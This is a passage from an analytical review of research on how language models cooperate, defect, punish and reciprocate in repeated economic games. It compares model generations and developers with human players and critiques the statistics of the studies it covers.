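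The paper's figures label the cooperation rates as prisoner's dilemma rates, but its tables show that the rates are averages over ten games. Four are prisoner's dilemmas and three are public goods games. The others involve harvesting a shared resource, splitting a restaurant bill and deciding whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when uncrowded. In the bar game, neither going nor staying at home is cooperative in itself. Two of the prisoner's dilemmas break the usual condition that 2R > T + S.

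A bigger problem is that the models faced different opponents. A reciprocator cooperates less when its partners defect more, even if it is just as willing to cooperate. Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72% of the rounds it was responding to, while Haiku 4.5's cooperated in 50%. If Opus 4.6 had returned favours and forgiven betrayals at the same rates, but its partners had cooperated only as often as Haiku's, it would have cooperated about 54% of the time instead of 71.5%. That would remove more than half of the 32-point gap between the two models. This calculation overcorrects somewhat, because some of Haiku's partners defected in response to Haiku's own defections.

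GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time even after its partner had cooperated, so different partners would not have raised its rate much. The differences between models are therefore real, but the 48-fold figure compares a small model in one experiment with a large model in another. Rates ranged from 1.5% to 56.8% in the experiment with sixteen models and from 23.0% to 71.5% in the experiment with nine.

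The human average of 37%, which Affonso places near the middle of this range, comes from one-shot games between people. It is weak evidence of how people would do over ten rounds against scripted opponents, some of which always defect.

### Changes between generations

The table compares models of the same class, from older to newer. All figures are percentages of cooperative moves.

| Class | Cooperation, older to newer |
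|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3, GPT-4.1 38.5, GPT-5 6.3 |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1, GPT-5 1.5 |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7, GPT-5.3 23.0, GPT-5.4 48.4 |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3, Gemini 2.5 28.5, Gemini 3 56.8 |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2, Gemini 3.1 35.7 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | 4.5 69.0, 4.6 70.9 |
| Anthropic, Opus | 4.5 70.4, 4.6 71.5 |

Affonso reports that cooperation fell 33-fold at OpenAI and rose nearly sevenfold at Google. The OpenAI figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. Between the two Mini models, the fall is eightfold. Affonso also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. By the paper's own figures, defection would rise from 50% to 94%, which is less than double. A buyer who relied on the old model to build relationships with suppliers would still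 notice the change.

Neither trend holds across all of the developer's models. GPT-5.4 reversed most of GPT-5.3's decline, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. The estimates for these large models are less precise, with only 56 cooperation trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro compared with 616 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, the 95% confidence intervals for the two Pro models don't overlap.

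Developers keep most training details secret, so outsiders can't tell what caused these shifts. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models are consistent because the company trains them on a written set of principles, a method called constitutional AI, but acknowledges that the data can't establish the cause.

### Does the developer matter most?

Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than size, reasoning ability or generation. The paper's averages give this only limited support. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in their cooperation rates, but assigning the seven developer labels at random would account for 25% on average. Separating the nine frontier models from the other sixteen accounts for 36%, compared with about 4% for a random split. This split also separates models that faced different opponents, so it doesn't isolate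 the effect of size.

Almost all of the developer effect comes from Anthropic. Without its six models, the developer accounts for only 11% of the variance, which is less than random labels would. Anthropic's models also explained their moves in similar words, while each OpenAI model's wording was closer to that of another developer's models than to that of OpenAI's other models.

The claim about reasoning is better supported, at least for two models that played both with and without it. Turning reasoning on changed Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate from 39.8% to 39.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 28.5% to 26.5%. Comparisons across the whole set are less reliable, because Affonso lists GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano as models that don't reason, although they reason by default.

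Evidence on whether larger models cooperate more is mixed. In *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about roughly 10,000 games between more than 100 models, smaller models defected more than larger ones from the same series. But Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, found that five small open models generally cooperated more than people. When partners changed from round to round, people cooperated 28.5% of the time and several of the models more than 80%. These models are older than most of those in Affonso's set, so the difference may be due to generation rather than size.

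Other comparisons between developers don't produce a stable ranking. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four recent models to write complete strategies, then simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Zúñiga Bolívar also found that the developer was the strongest predictor, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four, whereas OpenAI's newest small models are the least cooperative in Affonso's data.

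The differences in overall cooperation nearly disappear in a more controlled experiment. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 20 rounds against scripted partners, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. "Generous" partners rewarded cooperation and often overlooked defection, while "extortionate" partners cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating and defected the rest of the time. The experimenters also varied the partner's reputation and the facial expression it showed after each round.

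Overall, Claude cooperated 56.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 54.4% and Gemini 52.3%. Cooperation varied far more with the partner's behavior than between models, averaging 91% with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. A bad reputation also lowered cooperation, but cooperation recovered in all three models when the partner turned out to be generous.

De Melo and colleagues published in October 2026, but their models are from the same generation as Affonso's newest ones. Neither experiment shows how models released since mid-2026 treat their partners, and the earlier swings are a reason not to extrapolate to them.

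### The same models in earlier tournaments

Two of Affonso's models had already played in tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) describe in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. In most of the seven tournaments, two models competed against ten scripted strategies. Each tournament began with 24 players who all played one another, and after each phase the higher-scoring strategies took places from the others. The prompts included the usual payoffs, the stopping probability and a request for a short explanation before each move.

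| Stopping probability | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o Mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

A stopping probability of 75% is too high for any threat of punishment to sustain cooperation. Gemini switched to defecting almost constantly and grew from 2 players to 16. GPT-4o Mini became even more cooperative and had died out by the third phase. In one explanation, it wrote that the game had a 75% chance of ending, but it still cooperated to build trust for later rounds. Each tournament ran only once, so the population figures may partly reflect luck, but the gap in cooperation is too large to be explained by luck.

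Both models cooperated far more at the two lower stopping probabilities than in Affonso's games, where the cooperation rate was 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini. The games, opponents and prompts all differed, so it's impossible to tell which caused the difference.

Payne and Alloui-Cros call each model's pattern of responses a "fingerprint", but the pattern changes with the opponents. When the stopping probability was 10% and most opponents were scripts, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 15.5% of the time after being exploited. With the same stopping probability but mostly language models as opponents, it did so 47.3% of the time.

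The most forgiving player in that tournament was Claude 3 Haiku, which cooperated 62.6% of the time after being exploited and 39.7% after mutual defection. Affonso's forgiveness rate, which combines these two situations, was 5.1% for the later Haiku 4.5. Google's models also seem to have overtaken OpenAI's in cooperation. OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in all seven tournaments, and GPT-4o Mini still cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash in Affonso's data, but among their successors, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 57% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6%.

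### What models do in the last round

The table gives Affonso's cooperation rates for some of the models at the start and end of the ten-round games, in percent.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
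| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in a known last round. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time, but that figure combines partners who had cooperated with partners who had not. Since Opus 4.6 returned cooperation 93% of the time and almost never forgave a defection, it probably kept cooperating through the last round with nearly everyone who was cooperating with it.

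De Melo and colleagues' results fit this. They also allow a better comparison with humans, because people had played the same game against the same scripts in an earlier study. Last-round cooperation with generous partners was as follows.

| Player | Cooperated in the last round |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 of 90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 of 90 |
| People | 171 of 329 (52%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 90 |

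About half of people kept cooperating at the end with a partner who had treated them well. The usual figure of 10% to 20% comes from games between people, where many partners have already defected or are about to. Sonnet 4.6 is still more cooperative than people, and GPT-5.2 is much less so. Like GPT-5.2, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every ten-round game that Pal and colleagues ran.

Affonso interprets the Claude models' cooperation as a settled value, something they treat as worthwhile in itself. Their explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10. But a model that valued cooperation for its own sake should also cooperate in one-shot games, where *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defect. The Claude models also rarely cooperated with anyone who had just defected. All of these results would fit a narrower value of not betraying a partner who has behaved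 well. That value would have to vary between versions, because Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell by almost half in the last round and Sonnet 4.6's didn't fall at all.

These models may instead simply fail to reason backwards from the end, a possibility Affonso doesn't rule out. This seems unlikely for Sonnet 4.6. Defecting in the last round only requires recognising that nothing comes afterwards, not a chain of backward induction. De Melo and colleagues also ran a control game in which cooperating always earned more, whatever the partner did. Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in every round of it, even with partners who kept defecting, so it could evidently read a payoff table. Claude 3.5 and the other older models cooperated only about 60% of the time in that game, so confusion is a more plausible explanation for them.

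Partners can exploit last-round cooperation, whatever its cause. De Melo and colleagues warn that someone who knows which model they are dealing with could time a defection to take advantage of it. Affonso calls the Claude models' cooperation robust to endgame exploitation, but it is robust only in the sense that it continues, and a user whose model keeps cooperating loses points when the partner defects.

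A model that always defects at the end is predictable too. GPT-5.2 did so even against partners it expected to cooperate. It rated that expectation at 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the friendliest partner, so it was defecting for gain rather than to protect itself. A partner who knew GPT-5.2 would defect in the last round would have no reason to cooperate then either, and might start defecting earlier. The scripted partners couldn't learn, so GPT-5.2 never faced that response.

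## People and models in the same games

Most of the human figures so far come from experiments whose payoffs, instructions or length differed from those of the models' games. The comparison is closer when models play a game that people have already played. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 121 games in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, using three small open models and data from an experiment in Barcelona.

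### A grid of 121 games

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues ran the original experiment at a games festival in 2014. More than 500 visitors played one-round games on tablets against random opponents and earned lottery tickets according to their points. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 10 points (R), and mutual defection 5 (P). When only one player cooperated, the cooperator got the sucker's payoff (S), which ranged from 0 to 10, and the defector got the temptation payoff (T), which ranged from 5 to 15, giving 11 × 11 games.

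Only 25 of these games are prisoner's dilemmas. Most of the rest are harmony games (a player always earns more by cooperating), stag hunts (a player earns more by matching the other's choice) or snowdrift games (a player earns more by doing the opposite of the other).

The researchers sorted the players into five types. The largest group (30%) was "envious" and cooperated only when S was at least T, so they could never finish behind the other player. Pessimists (21%) cooperated when S was above P, because cooperating then made the worst possible outcome less bad. Optimists (20%) cooperated when R was above T, because mutual cooperation was then the best possible outcome. Another 17% always cooperated, and 12% followed no clear rule. The last column shows the cooperation rates these shares imply if players without a rule cooperate half the time.

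| Game | Payoffs | Equilibrium prediction | Cooperation implied by the five types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony, S at least T | S > 5, T < 10 | All cooperate | 94% |
| Harmony, S below T | S > 5, T < 10 | All cooperate | 64% |
| Snowdrift | S > 5, T > 10 | Some cooperate | 44% |
| Stag hunt | S < 5, T < 10 | All cooperate or all defect | 43% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | S < 5, T > 10 | All defect | 23% |

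Over the whole grid, the five types would cooperate 47% of the time. People cooperated 48% of the time, though their rates outside the first row were more even than the table suggests.

### Which models matched people

Cera Palatsi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, collecting 20 answers per game from each. They used mean squared difference and correlation to measure how closely each model matched people. For the mean squared difference, they squared the gap between the model's and people's cooperation rates in each game, then averaged the results. If a model cooperates 60% of the time in a game and people cooperate 40% of the time, the squared gap is 0.2², or 0.04. The correlation shows whether the model cooperates more in the games where people cooperate more, even if their overall rates differ.

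| | Average cooperation | Squared difference from people | Correlation with people | Squared difference from equilibrium | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.0% | – | – | 0.096 | 0.78 |
| Equilibrium | 50.0% | 0.096 | 0.78 | – | – |
| Llama | 40.2% | 0.031 | 0.89 | 0.089 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 56.8% | 0.065 | 0.79 | 0.036 | 0.93 |
| Mistral | 72.2% | 0.091 | 0.70 | 0.182 | 0.60 |

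Llama came closest to people, with a typical gap of about 18 percentage points per game, compared with 31 for equilibrium play. With only 20 answers per game, chance can add up to 0.0125 to a squared difference, so Llama's true fit may be somewhat better. Qwen played close to equilibrium, and Mistral resembled neither people nor equilibrium play. The average is a poor guide to fit, because equilibrium play has the average closest to people's but the largest squared difference from them.

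The equilibrium benchmark also depends on a choice by the researchers. A stag hunt has one equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and another in which everyone defects. Cera Palatsi and colleagues chose between them by simulating a population that starts with half its members cooperating. A different starting point would have changed the benchmark, and perhaps Qwen's score.

When the researchers asked Llama for just a letter, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared after they told the model to compare the payoffs step by step and used Qwen to filter out illogical answers. For both the instruction and the filter, they chose the wording that produced the most cooperation in games where S was at least T. People also cooperate most in those games, so this choice may have increased the resemblance, but it doesn't explain why Llama cooperated less in the other games.

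The researchers also stressed in the prompt that only a player's own points counted, because the models had been defecting to beat the other player even when this hurt both. Almost a third of the people at the festival played to stay ahead. If the same correction had changed how they played, the human results would have been different.

### Games that nobody has played

Cera Palatsi and colleagues then varied both S and T from 0 to 20, which added 320 games. Llama cooperated often when S was at least T, except when both were close to zero. When S was below T, it cooperated clearly less once T rose above 10.

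Between two of the new games, the equilibrium share of cooperators rises only from 57% (S = 18, T = 20) to 65% (S = 20, T = 18), but Llama's pattern implies a jump from low to high cooperation. The researchers preregistered the design for a human experiment but report no human data.

The five human types also predict a jump in cooperation, because the envious players start to cooperate when S reaches T. Together, the five types' rules imply 44% cooperation in the first game and 74% in the second. If people do behave as Llama did, that would be evidence against equilibrium theory, but it wouldn't show that a language model predicts people better than five short rules from 2016. A useful test would compare the predictions of Llama, the five rules and equilibrium theory with people's actual choices.

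### Good at self-interest, bad at taking turns

Repeated games can show how a player treats a partner over time, which a one-round game can't. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play 1,224 games of ten rounds each. The article appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, but the newest models it tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, date from 2023, so the results describe an early generation.

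The models did well in games that reward self-interest. GPT-4 earned 87% of the maximum score in the prisoner's dilemma family. In the standard version, it played grim trigger, defecting in every round after its partner's first defection. Against a scripted partner that defected only in the first round, GPT-4 scored 90 points and the partner 10. If GPT-4 had kept cooperating, it would have scored 72 and the partner 82. Defecting therefore earned GPT-4 18 more points but lowered the pair's total by 54. Against a partner that retaliated, it would have lowered GPT-4's own score too.

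After Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began to cooperate again, as people do when they learn the same thing.

The models did worse in games that required coordination, such as the battle of the sexes. In this game, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. Each has a different favourite, and matching on it pays that player 10 and the other 7. People often take turns between the two options. When a scripted partner did this, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so they matched in only half the rounds. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 scored 50 and its partner 35, but each would have scored 85 if GPT-4 had taken turns too.

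When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its alternating partner's next move, it predicted correctly from the fifth round on, or from the third when they showed it the same game as an outside observer. Asking GPT-4 for a prediction before each of its own choices was enough to make it alternate too.

Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, telling them that the opponent might be a human or a machine. Some played the ordinary version and others the version that predicted first. People playing the second version coordinated more often in the battle of the sexes and earned about 0.7 points more per round. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose slightly, but people's scores didn't clearly change. People were also more likely to think this version was human. No people played each other, so the experiment can't show how closely either version resembled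 a normal human partner.

### Noticing what an opponent does

There are two direct comparisons of how quickly people and models work out an opponent's behavior. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent switched strategy partway through. The best model adjusted in an average of 3.7 rounds, compared with 5.4 for people.

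This result deserves little weight because only ten people took part and the paper contradicts itself. Singh and colleagues write in the abstract that models adapt as well as people or better, but in the introduction that models adapt worse. They also write that people cooperated more than the model after the switch, but their table shows 62% for people and 67% for the model. The scores also don't fit the stated payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player who cooperates 81% of the time can average at most 3.4 points a round, but the table lists 4.25 for the model.

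Much better evidence comes from rock-paper-scissors. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared records of 411 people, who had each played 300 rounds against one of 15 bots, with games that four models played against the same bots under nearly the same instructions. Every bot followed a pattern that an attentive player could exploit. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner, but by the end people won about as often. The fourth model, the smaller GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the game went on.

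To find out what produced these results, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a short program to better predict a player's next move. They kept the simplest programs that predicted well. The programs for people and for the three stronger models had the same two parts. One learned which moves had worked well, and the other tracked what the opponent tended to do.

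The programs differed in what they recorded about the opponent's moves. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The Gemini programs counted how often each move followed each other move, and the GPT-5.1 program kept an even more detailed record. If an opponent keeps repeating the sequence rock, paper, scissors, a simple count shows each move a third of the time, which doesn't help predict the next one, while the Gemini programs' record shows that paper always follows rock.

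These programs describe behavior and may not correspond to what happens inside a person or a model. The human program also describes people on average, so an expert might need a more elaborate one. Apart from a small bonus for winning, one player's gain in rock-paper-scissors is the other's loss, so the experiment tests skill at prediction, not willingness to cooperate. The results also show how quickly findings about models go out of date. Wang and colleagues contrast them with a 2024 study in which GPT-4 was worse than people at a ten-round version of the game.

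### First transfers and repayments

In the trust game, models resembled people more when starting an exchange than when responding. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared the winter 2023–24 versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini) with 82 women from an earlier laboratory experiment. The sender and receiver each began with 12 points. The sender could pass 0, 4, 8 or 12 points to the receiver, and the experimenter tripled the points sent.

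In the one-shot game, people and all three models sent about half. People then returned 17% of what they held, and the models returned 23% to 32%. At these rates, a sender who passed 8 points would get back about 6 from a person, a loss of about 2, and between 8 and 12 from a model.

The differences grew when the same pair played six rounds. People returned 34% in the first round, twice as much as in the one-shot game, presumably because they now had a relationship to protect. ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, but Claude and Bard returned 17% to 21%, less than they had in the one-shot game.

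The models showed little reciprocity. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, a human sender passed on about 14 points more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard hardly reacted, and Claude sent slightly less. Telling a model to be selfish or unselfish changed its transfers at least twice as much as switching to another company's model did.

The method may explain part of this. Each request to a chatbot produced 30 one-shot games or 5 repeated games in which the model played itself. A model that produces a whole batch of games at once may be less likely to treat each move as a response to another player than one that receives the moves one at a time.

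### How people treat machines

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. In equilibrium, everyone picks 0. The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude.

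Most of that drop came from students who switched to 0. They said they expected the models to reason well or, more surprisingly, to cooperate, perhaps because three players who all pick 0 share the prize. But both models, again from 2023, picked 50. The students' mistake didn't hurt their chances of winning, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who pick 50.

AI can also change how people treat each other. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, ran a one-shot public goods game in groups of four. Each member had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 to each member of the group. The main comparison covers 161 people, none of whom could use AI. The researchers told half of them that nobody else in the group could use it either, and the other half that some members might.

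| | Others can't use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| What people thought others would find appropriate | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Felt closeness to the group (1 to 11) | 6.2 | 5.0 |

Contributions were 22% lower in the second group. Atella-Suri and Kube give 29% because they divide the gap by the smaller number. Most people in both groups gave more when others gave more, but for each extra token the others gave on average, those who knew that others might use AI raised their own contribution by 0.14 tokens less than the other group did.

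The same people also played a game in which the group's return depended on the lowest effort anyone put in. Effort fell from 12.6 to 10.4 hours out of 20 when AI advice was possible, although Atella-Suri and Kube had expected this to help, since a good adviser would point out that everyone gains from high effort. Neither this effect nor the one on contributions is very secure, as a standard two-sided test on the reported averages gives p-values of about 0.05 for effort and 0.07 for contributions.

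Another possible explanation is unequal treatment. The second group couldn't use AI while others perhaps could, and people may give less to a group that treats them worse. Giving some members a calculator and banning it for the rest would show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

Other results are mixed. Atella-Suri and Kube describe an experiment in which Dvorak and colleagues let AI make the partner's decisions outright. People became less fair, trusting and cooperative when they knew this, but not when they were unsure whether they faced a person or an AI. *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) finds that in groups of people and AI agents, cooperation depends on how members behave, not on whether one of them is an AI. Members of those groups saw only combined results, which makes it hard to blame any one member. In Atella-Suri and Kube's one-shot games, people saw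 no results before choosing, so they had only the mention of AI to guide them.

Whether AI advice makes people selfish depends on the model. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two recent chatbots 100 times each how much to contribute. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 answers. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 answers and all 20 tokens in 54. Its average recommendation was therefore at least 10.8 tokens, more than people gave in either group. People who contributed less because they feared AI-advised players would free-ride would have been right about ChatGPT users but, on average, wrong about Gemini users.

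### What a matching average can hide

An average doesn't show how much players differ. In Ou and colleagues' one-shot game, transfers varied twice as much among people as within any one model. The rules of the five Barcelona types imply 43% cooperation in a stag hunt, and a model that cooperates at random 43% of the time would match that rate. But most people follow a rule, so if each played two stag hunts, about 94% would make the same choice both times. The random model would do so only 51% of the time. In a simulated society of such models, no agent could find a reliable partner and stay with it.

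A model can also match people's average behaviour while following a different rule. Together, the five types cooperate at almost the same rate in stag hunts and snowdrift games, but the optimists cooperate in stag hunts and the pessimists in snowdrift games. A model that cooperated 43% of the time in every game would fit both rates. But if S rose from 4 to 6 in a stag hunt with T at 8, the pessimists would start cooperating and human cooperation would rise to about 64%, while the model's would stay at 43%. Similarly, a model could match the villagers' average ultimatum offer but fail to reproduce the fall in their offers as the sum grew.

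A third possibility is that the model has seen the results before, since Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues published theirs in 2016 and the data are public. Cera Palatsi and colleagues reply that the 320 new games can't be in any training text, and that three models trained on similar text played very differently. The first point is sound, but the new games can't show whether models play like people until people have played them too. The second is weaker, since models can differ in what they retain. While writing the prompt, Cera Palatsi and colleagues also found that words such as "opponent" and "cooperate" led models to rely on memorised games.

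Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, takes the memory argument further and proposes that models play famous games by retrieving the textbook solution, whereas people have limited attention and depart from that solution systematically. This would fit Qwen, but it doesn't fit one of the comparisons Teo lists, in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The textbook solution is to defect, and people usually cooperate in 37% of these games, so GPT-3.5 was further from it than people are.

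How closely a model needs to match people depends on what it is used for. The chatbots of 2023 would have correctly forecast the average amount that strangers send in a one-shot trust game, but they would have failed to forecast how trust develops between two people over six rounds, because they mostly didn't respond to what the other player had done.

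## Paying to punish free-riders

In a two-player game, a player can punish a defector by defecting in return. This works badly in a public goods game, because a player who stops contributing also hurts the members who contributed. Some experimenters therefore let players pay to reduce a specific member's earnings, which economists call costly punishment. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave groups of language models this option in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. The conventional models mostly cooperated, while several of the reasoning models free-rode on others' contributions.

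### One round in numbers

Seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chooses between two groups, a sanctioning group whose members can punish and reward each other and a group that allows neither. Each player then gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into their group's fund. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members. Members of the sanctioning group can then spend up to 20 extra tokens punishing or rewarding each other. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from its target, and each token spent on reward gives its target 1. Players keep what they don't spend.

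Suppose all seven join the sanctioning group. The table shows what they earn in one round if everyone contributes 20 tokens, and if one contributes nothing.

| | Everyone contributes | One free-rides | One free-rides, one member spends 6 tokens on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-rider | – | 67.4 | 49.4 |
| Punisher | – | – | 41.4 |
| Each other contributor | 52.0 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Group total | 364 | 352 | 328 |

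Each token contributed returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the player who gave it, so a free-rider earns 15.4 more by keeping all 20 tokens than by contributing them. A player who spends six tokens on punishment takes 18 from the free-rider, which makes free-riding less profitable than contributing, but the punisher ends the round with less than anyone else.

The punishment loses the group 24 tokens. If the free-rider contributes from then on, the group earns 12 more tokens per round and makes up the loss in two rounds. The punisher gets 4.6 tokens from each new contribution, so they also recover the 6 tokens they spent within two rounds. But the other five contributors get the same 4.6 tokens without paying, so each member would prefer that someone else do the punishing, which makes punishment a second social dilemma.

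Rewards are a more expensive way than punishment to make contributing worthwhile. Offsetting the 15.4 tokens takes 16 tokens of reward for each contributor, compared with 6 tokens of punishment for each free-rider. But when all members contribute, they can keep rewarding each other equally, and each gets back what they spend.

The incentive to contribute also depends on how many players join a group. A player alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for each token contributed, so the selfish choice is to contribute everything.

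### What the models gave

The game follows a human experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in 2006. The table gives the results for people and models, with o3-mini at three settings for how long it reasons.

| Player | Tokens contributed (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishment tokens per reward token | Earnings per round |
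|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (at the end) | Near 0% (at the end) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
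| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The four conventional models contributed 15.4 tokens on average, and the five reasoning configurations contributed 9.5, about 62% as much. Only o1-mini gave less than half the conventional average, though o1-preview and o3-mini at its low setting also gave less than half as much as Llama. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each model five times, except o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, which they ran once because of the expense.

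The conventional models reached high contributions and sustained them. Contributions from o1-mini fell towards zero as it left the sanctioning group. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini contributed roughly half the endowment whatever happened. The two models that were run only once switched between giving and withholding. The average for o1-preview is particularly misleading, because about 95% of its contributions were either at least 15 tokens or at most 5.

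Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that people moved into the sanctioning group over time, even if they had first preferred the other one. Most of the conventional models also ended up there, but they divided their tokens differently between punishment and reward. People spent about five tokens on punishment for every three on reward, while Llama spent about one for every seventeen.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether the models understand deterrence at all. We can't tell from the ratio, because the conventional groups had no free-riders and little to punish. Better evidence comes from a version where punishment removed only 1 token instead of 3. Llama still contributed 94% of its endowment, so its cooperation evidently didn't depend on a threat of heavy fines.

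Punishment also explains why the most generous groups weren't the richest. GPT-4o contributed the least of the conventional models but earned the most, since it almost never punished. With o3-mini at its high setting, contributions alone would have brought earnings to about 47.5 tokens per player per round, but punishment reduced them to 37. Each player would have earned 40 if none of the seven had contributed or punished.

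(The 40-token figure assumes that both groups get the extra 20 tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mention them only for the sanctioning group, but their sample records and the average earnings fit the game only if everyone received them.)

### Cheaper cooperation and larger endowments

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also changed the rules for Llama and o1-mini to check that their behavior was stable. The same runs test whether the models respond to costs and stakes.

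| Version | Llama contributes | o1-mini contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Original (multiplier 1.6, endowment 20) | 94% | 27% |
| Multiplier 1.2 | 94% | 20% |
| Multiplier 2.5 | 94% | 7% |
| Endowment 10 | 95% | 50% |
| Endowment 40 | 86% | 15% |

A higher multiplier reduces what a player loses by contributing. With a multiplier of 2.5 and seven members, each token contributed returns 0.36 to the giver instead of 0.23, and the group gains more too. Yet o1-mini contributed least in that version, and Llama's contributions did not respond to the multiplier. Neither pattern makes much sense for a player who weighs the loss from contributing.

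When a larger endowment raised the stakes, from 10 tokens to 40, o1-mini's contribution rose only from 5 tokens to 6, so the share it gave fell by more than two-thirds. Each variation ran only once, and o1-mini's results varied a lot, so chance may account for part of that drop.

### Reasoning steps for GPT-4o

The two kinds of model in these groups differ in many ways besides reasoning. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, began with a cleaner comparison that used the same model, GPT-4o, throughout. It played a one-round public goods game for four players. Each player could keep 100 points or contribute them, and the experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among all four, so a contributor got back 50 of their own 100 points.

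GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out five or six reasoning steps first, its cooperation dropped by about 60%. With 15 steps, it contributed 33% of the time. In a separate test, they asked it to answer, reflect, consider the outcomes and answer again, which reduced cooperation by 58%.

The test of reflection is less convincing than the one with written steps. Asking a model to answer again suggests that something was wrong with its first answer, and a model that had almost always cooperated could only change by defecting more. Asking a model that normally defects to reflect would show whether reflection makes models more selfish or just makes them change their answers.

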